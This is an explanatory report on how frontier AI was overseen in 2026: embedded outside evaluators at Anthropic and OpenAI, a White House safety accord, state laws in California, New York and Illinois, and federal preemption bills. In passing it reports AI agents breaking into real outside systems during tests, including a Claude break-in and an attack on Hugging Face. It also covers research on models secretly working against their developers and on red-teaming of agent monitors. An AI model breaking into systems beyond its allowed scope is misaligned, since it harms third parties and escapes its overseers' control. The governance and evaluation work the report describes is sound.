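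METR (2026) did a typical evaluation before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the model over the internet, including a version without the usual safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the page. The October review was closer to an audit because it examined a company's claims, though only on paper.

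Four terms of an outside evaluation matter more than what it is called. If the company chooses the evaluator, it can avoid the ones likely to embarrass it, and if it also pays, the evaluator has a reason to stay agreeable. Limits on what the evaluator may see determine which failures it can discover, and control over publication determines whether anyone else hears of them. If any of these terms is bad enough, even a scrupulously honest evaluator can produce a misleading picture.

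An evaluator's findings also depend on the question they are asked. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. An evaluator who only checks a company's claims may miss problems those claims don't cover.

### Two pledges and a White House accord

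Embedded evaluators were the first step in Amodei's September plan. They would have access like an employee's, watching models in training and talking to the people building them. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also give outsiders "employee-like access".

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, from a conservative outlet, quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

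1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from the other layers and makes sure the company acts on what they find.

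The design is sensible because, if all four layers had worked at OpenAI that summer, the warnings of May and June would have had several chances to reach someone with the authority to stop the tests. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards.

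The signatories conceded that it might make sense to write these steps into law as the technology develops. Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Even a voluntary public promise can have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's false statements about its own practices as deception. A signatory that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor would be taking a legal risk, but one that hired a weak auditor would face much less risk.

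Since then, companies have mainly made private agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have each announced evaluators, and OpenAI says its agreements support its commitments under the accord.

### Anthropic lets METR in

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess, a test Accenture fails. Choosing Accenture also fits poorly with Anthropic's own criteria, which, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*,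 include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

The arrangement with METR is much stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic then became more flexible. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors.

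The METR team has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because METR's staff may also work with its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment. In return, METR keeps the team separate from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects.

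Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly that a redaction is excessive without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

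Redactions have already limited what readers can learn from a separate METR project, which had begun months earlier. On 5 November METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had seen scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Readers would need those parts to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

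Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI development would undermine efforts to reduce its risks. The first protects Anthropic, which was two weeks away from selling shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell which reason explains each redaction.

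The companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic set that threshold in its voluntary safety policy and can revise it. The August report lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the policy's recent changes. The update may only clarify the rule, but a company that sets the limit and decides whether it has reached it depends very little on its evaluator. McCandlish promised a report on how Anthropic measures up to the policy, along with new safety and security measures.

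### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups on 16 November, the same day California sued it. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will assess the tests OpenAI uses to check alignment after training. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

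The terms of Anthropic's arrangement below come from Reuters and Clubic. The terms of OpenAI's come from Mowshowitz, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes the agreements at length. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

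| Arrangement | Team and length | Staff and internal messages | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal systems roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors; staff encouraged to share information | No veto on findings about risk; narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; no access to Slack, its internal messaging system | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
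| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Agreed records of that run; no Slack | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Approved researchers; no Slack | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers embedded in the company | "Deep access" to models and systems; no Slack | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

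These projects are useful, and Apollo's terms contain a good rule on unfavourable findings, but the evaluators still have less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If a staff member who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage the people an auditor most wants to hear from.

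Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule is defensible because a casual remark may be wrong or half-remembered. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers may still be unable to guess what is missing.

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which I think is the most important criticism of their scope. Apollo may discover that a model would try to escape, but no one is assigned to ask why the managers on duty let a test continue after an alert, the question left over from July. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's project is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed, although METR will set its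 own priorities within the chosen run.

*The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is decent evidence that the company is independent-minded. But its work, as described, is mostly a service to the developer, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the groups were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may be true of the tools, but Altman's promise had been broader.

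### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Two of the three have linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators, but OpenAI denies the link. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety.

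These accounts may be closer than they sound. A company that admits outsiders has to limit what staff may tell them, and it can reasonably discipline people who ignore those limits. The dispute is over whether the limits were fair and whether OpenAI applied them to these three as it would have to others, and outsiders can't settle either question. Either way, an OpenAI employee who considers telling Apollo something awkward now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with evaluators.

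All three have criticised the November agreements. Balesni says that in his last week he watched outside auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised more. Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. They are former employees with a grievance, but the terms in the table support them on this point.

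### Bank examiners and company auditors

Anthropic, like Amodei, compares its evaluators to bank examiners, arguing that a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. The company concedes that the comparison is imperfect, and Karpf's objection about legal force still holds.

Bank examiners and METR also differ on the four terms. A bank can't choose its examiners or decide which records they see. Many banks do pay for their examiners. American national banks, for example, fund their regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, through compulsory fees. The regulator sets the fee and the bank can't withhold it, so paying gives the bank no influence. METR has better terms on publication, however, because a bank examiner's findings are confidential by law and rarely reach the bank's customers.

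Legal authority doesn't guarantee a tough examiner either. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012 after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied it, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right. Embedding always carries this risk, because evaluators who spend months in a company's office may come to see its problems as its staff do.

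Financial auditors are the nearer comparison, since the company hires and pays them and they publish an opinion. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. American securities rules also forbid an auditor to have a direct business relationship with a client. A joint business group like the one Anthropic has with Accenture would break that rule if it applied to AI. (Accenture, as it happens, was the consulting arm of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, until it broke away in 2000.)

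Some of the best evidence on companies paying their own auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. The factories then cut their pollution, presumably because they expected honest readings.

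Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model has hidden aims, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the remedy might. Developers could pay into a common fund, and someone else could assign the evaluators. METR already avoids part of the problem by raising its own money, and it reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its access still depends on the companies' goodwill.

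### What Illinois will require

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the law, signed in July, as the first state law of its kind. If it survives federal attempts to override state AI laws, these developers will no longer be able to decline an audit or let a pilot lapse after six weeks.

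A duty to be audited may do little by itself to change who chooses and pays the auditor. Companies that must have an audit normally hire the auditor themselves. Under SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, developers would have hired an auditor each year, published a redacted report and shown the attorney general the full version on request. If every large developer had to buy an audit each year, a good evaluator could survive losing one client. But a developer could also shop around for a lenient auditor, unless "independent" excluded firms that have other business with it.

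A legal duty should make a bigger difference to access. Today an evaluator who can't see enough can only complain or walk away, and the company loses some good publicity. If an audit is compulsory, an auditor who refuses to sign leaves the company in breach of the law, and so has bargaining power. The most valuable change to publication would be to let a public official read the redacted material. McCandlish's worry about giving rivals a roadmap is a good reason to keep METR's evidence off the internet, but not to withhold it from an official bound to secrecy.

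### Few evaluators, young standards and some results

Defenders of the voluntary approach fairly point out that hardly anyone is qualified to do this work. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, studied its research speed, tested both companies' models, taken part in the Hugging Face investigation and placed staff inside Anthropic, and it is due to start work on OpenAI's training run. The reviewers in the Hugging Face investigation had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If a law required thorough audits of every developer tomorrow, most of the audits would be superficial. Assigning evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, also makes little sense while there are only a handful.

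Companies also have some reason to worry about sharing secrets with outside evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Standards are also at an early stage, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the rules for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched an organisation called AVERI in January 2026. It has proposed four levels of assurance, so that readers could tell a light check from a deep one. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes this framework and some progress on confidentiality, including tests in which, as three Google DeepMind researchers put it, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This prevents the developer from training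 its model to pass those specific tests. These methods suit evaluations better than audits, because encryption can't reveal whether a manager ignored a warning.

But standards are lacking partly because the matter has been left to the companies. Evaluators learn what to ask for by doing the work, so they learn less whenever OpenAI or Anthropic narrows an agreement. The accord leaves firms to draft the standards they will have to meet.

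Voluntary access has nevertheless produced findings that the companies wouldn't have reached alone. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and didn't find adequate support for its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR issued an updated review. In separate three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, outsiders attacked the systems that monitor the companies' own agents and found new weaknesses at both companies.

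In the clearest case, preparing records for an outside evaluator led Anthropic to find its own mistake before the evaluator had examined anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its hacking tests and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into real outside systems three times. In August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found no others as serious.

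## California, New York and Illinois: state laws and the federal effort to override them

Anthropic chose to search 481 million transcripts for break-ins, but no federal law required it to. Congress has passed no law regulating frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have, and their laws are so alike that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a national standard in practice. To avoid all three, a developer would have to stay out of states where about a fifth of Americans live. Since 2025, the Trump administration and many Republicans in Congress have tried to override state laws of this kind.

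California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills had turned from liability towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, though it gives large developers until 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor.

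### Whom the laws cover

Under California's SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York uses the same two thresholds, and Illinois modelled its law on California's and New York's.

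The revenue test exempts start-ups from publishing a safety framework, but it also exempts a laboratory with billions from investors and few customers. Such a laboratory must still report critical safety incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. Computing power is also a rough measure, since an efficiently trained model could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change these definitions.

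The California and New York laws also exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A state can therefore require Anthropic to explain how it manages dangerous capabilities, but it has almost no control over how a federal agency uses them.

### What the public sees and what only the state sees

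A large developer in California must publish a framework that explains how it decides which capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must review the framework every year. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outsiders played in them. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

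Other information goes only to officials. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries, incident reports and any reports from employees are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. With only a handful of large developers, it may struggle to publish much detail without revealing which ones were involved.

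An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the assessments of internal use public. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the removal of this requirement among several late concessions. The change matters more in hindsight because the Hugging Face attack and the cryptography findings both came out of companies' internal testing.

New York copied most of this but gave the job to a stronger supervisor. According to the text on the New York State Senate website, the law sets up an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers must each pay a share of the office's costs, much as national banks do for their supervisor. The office can write rules, including ones that require more reporting or publication. Where California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, New York gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason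 to believe one has happened.

The RAISE Act also bars large developers from building, releasing or running a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The requirement is weaker than a licence because the statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

In Illinois, incident reports go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, also within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Republican senators advertised the law, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes its sponsors as broadly bipartisan, which suggests that AI regulation divides the parties less in the states than in Washington.

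### A duty to disclose and a power to stop

Under the California and New York laws, the attorney general can sue for a penalty if a developer fails to publish or report, makes a misleading statement, or breaks its own framework, but neither law lets an official stop a model. The Illinois law follows the same pattern and adds an annual audit.

SB 53 comes closest to restraining conduct by requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company has promised not to release a certain kind of model without certain safeguards, breaking that promise is now illegal. But the company can rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore lower its standard and release a model a few weeks before explaining the change.

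A company can also benefit from vague wording in the safety rules it drafts for itself, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check the draft. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

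SB 1047, by contrast, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have allowed the attorney general to seek a court order. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* quotes Newsom's view that the earlier bill was not the "best approach" to real threats. His view has some merit, because judges applying such a ban to a new technology would have very little to guide them in deciding which risks are unreasonable, while a few years of published frameworks would give them something to compare.

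Required disclosure can also support lawsuits brought under other laws. California's suit against OpenAI rests on older laws but includes a claim that the company misled the public. The more a company has to publish about its safety practices, the easier it is to show that one of its statements was false.

### Eight minutes of revenue

California's maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, and New York's is $3 million for a repeat violation. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, it takes in $1 million in just under eight minutes and $3 million in about 23 minutes.

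Earlier proposals would have allowed larger fines. A previous version of SB 53 set a maximum of $10 million. SB 1047 would have allowed fines, in the most serious cases, of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for a later one. If that computing cost $1 billion, the limits would be $100 million and $300 million.

A small fine can be enough when obeying the law is cheap. Publishing a document costs very little, and no large company wants to lose a lawsuit over paperwork. The fine is weakest in the cases that matter most, such as when a framework requires a company to hold back its best model for a month. Anthropic was taking in more than $5 billion a month, and if even a tenth of that depended on the release, the delay would cost hundreds of times the maximum penalty.

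Other consequences may do more:

- Investors can sue a listed company, which Anthropic now is, for misstating how it manages risk.
- SB 53's duties add to other laws and don't replace them. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, so the attorney general could probably use it to seek a court order over a breach.
- Banks and hospitals that buy AI have regulators of their own, and would find it awkward to keep a supplier that had lied about safety.
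- Liability for damage grows with the damage, so unlike a fixed fine it remains a serious threat to a very rich company.

After Enron, Congress changed securities law to make chief executives certify their companies' accounts, and they can be imprisoned for knowingly certifying false ones. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a named executive to sign the developer's safety framework.

### Whistleblowers

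Employees often know about a problem before any official does. SB 53 protects some of them when they report a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to deal with it. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking SB 53 or creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter, withholding each report from any director accused in it.

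An employee who suffers retaliation for a disclosure can sue without waiting for the attorney general, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

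However, the protection covers only the few employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees agents escaping from a test may not qualify, and the legislature dropped contractors from the bill. Everyone else depends on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking. That law offers limited help because much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal.

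The people an employee may talk to under SB 53 also don't include journalists or outside evaluators. The law therefore doesn't clearly protect an employee who tells an evaluator such as METR something the company wanted to keep quiet. The disputed dismissals at OpenAI make this gap more worrying. A legislature that now relies on outside audits, as Illinois does, has good reason to protect employees who talk to evaluators.

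New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there rely on the state's general labour law. Illinois requires confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Connecticut has passed a narrower law that covers only internal reporting and whistleblowers, according to *United States*, a November 2026 survey by the lawyer Jonathan Tam.

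### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's policy staff published a post calling SB 53 an important foundation and asking California to extend it (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models, during training and testing, for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. It also wanted stronger measures to stop models from circumventing internal controls.

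Engadget calls this a reversal because OpenAI had opposed the law in 2024, but the bill before the legislature that year was SB 1047. On SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom in 2025 to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to comparable federal or European commitments. SB 53 includes a version of this idea, letting the Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident reporting in place of the state's if the federal rules are at least as strict.

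OpenAI's amendment would have covered the July attack, which shows that the company had learned something from it. The amendment would also require OpenAI's competitors to adopt a measure that OpenAI was already building for itself, and it would not let the state halt a test. The legislature had hardly any time to act on the proposal before its session ended on 31 August. A newly elected legislature convenes on 7 December.

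### The moratorium and the executive order

The federal attempt to override state AI laws started in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. A budget bill can pass the Senate without the 60 votes that most legislation needs, but only if its provisions concern federal money. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the ban to meet this rule by making it a condition of federal broadband grants. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill.

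President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome, and states on the list could lose some broadband money. Despite the threat, Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act days later, as the law firm Jones Walker points out.

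A president can't repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute, places too great a burden on trade between states, or breaches the Constitution in some other way. Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI. On trade, the Supreme Court in 2023 upheld a California law on pork that in practice regulates how farmers in other states house their pigs. Free speech may be the better argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they handle categories such as hate speech, because it compelled them to express opinions. A developer could make the same argument about having to write about catastrophic risk, though an account of its own safety procedures is closer to the factual disclosures that courts usually allow. Almost a year after the order, SB 53 was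 still in force.

In March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework, a short list of recommendations to Congress. It called for barring states from regulating how companies develop AI, while letting them keep their general fraud laws and their powers to protect children. It also advised against creating a new federal regulator. Anthropic then announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) sees a remarkable shift after the announcement among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and working mainly to override state safety laws.

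### From a ceiling to a floor

On 4 June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would impose binding federal duties on developers and, in exchange, bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. States would keep their laws on how people use AI.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two large software and technology trade associations among the act's supporters. It lists the AFL-CIO trade union federation, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge among the groups that attacked its override of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock called the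 draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier safety, but thought that overriding so many state laws made it worse than nothing.

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process." The override, now narrower, would have barred states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On 19 November, two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so that federal law would set a minimum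 that states could exceed. Obernolte had not signed on to it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|---|
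| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | The release of any advanced model that lacks prior approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Release of a model that fails government standards; growth in capabilities faster than a set limit |

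The MONITOR Act is a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does, and a public statute would be better than private talks between the NSA and a few companies. But the Act requires approval only when a model is released. OpenAI would not have needed approval for the prototype that helped to attack Hugging Face, because it was never going to release that model.

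The original FRONTIER Act applied at an earlier stage. It let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development work if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power could in principle cover a test inside a company, but the secretary would first have to hear about the test and then decide that hundreds of agents breaking into one platform met that standard.

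The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the July case, because government evaluators would already be on site and would test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also allow CAISI to limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and to require a level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, as OpenAI's did against Hugging Face. Most of this would begin only 18 months after the bill became law, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once.

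A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. Defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, about a ninth of what Anthropic took in each day that autumn. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. But its definitions include only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others, so it would probably not have covered that attack.

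Under all these bills, the official who could block a model works for the president. A statute with a stated threshold would make decisions like the June ban on two Anthropic models easier to challenge, if Congress also lets the courts review them.

### One national rule or many

The case for a single national rule is fairly strong. A model is the same in Ohio as in California, and fifty sets of rules for one product would be wasteful. Federal agencies have classified intelligence and technical staff that a state emergency office lacks. A national rule may also be more accountable, because if California's law governs developers everywhere, people in other states live under rules made by legislators they can't vote out.

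The argument that differing state laws waste developers' effort is weaker against these laws. New York rewrote the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and Illinois copied both, so a large developer can meet most of the duties with one set of documents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed the states that require them.

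The main argument for leaving states free to regulate AI is that they have acted and Congress hasn't. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them. Banking is a cautionary example. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from state laws against predatory lending, some of which were stricter than federal rules, and the mortgage crisis followed a few years later. Economists disagree about how much the exemption contributed, but it stopped state officials who had seen the problem early from enforcing those laws against national banks.

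A federal minimum standard would resolve much of this dispute, because it would protect every American and still let states go further. But it wouldn't give companies the uniform rules they want, and some have pressed for a law that goes further towards uniformity. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is now. Anthropic had supported SB 53 a year earlier.

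### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and investors also tried to influence who would write these laws, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which favours light national rules and is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state races. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. On these early figures, the side that wanted lighter rules had more than nine times as much money as its opponents, who got much of their funding from a leading AI company.

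Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Spending against a candidate in one district can also discourage legislators elsewhere from sponsoring such bills, since they see that they might be targeted too.

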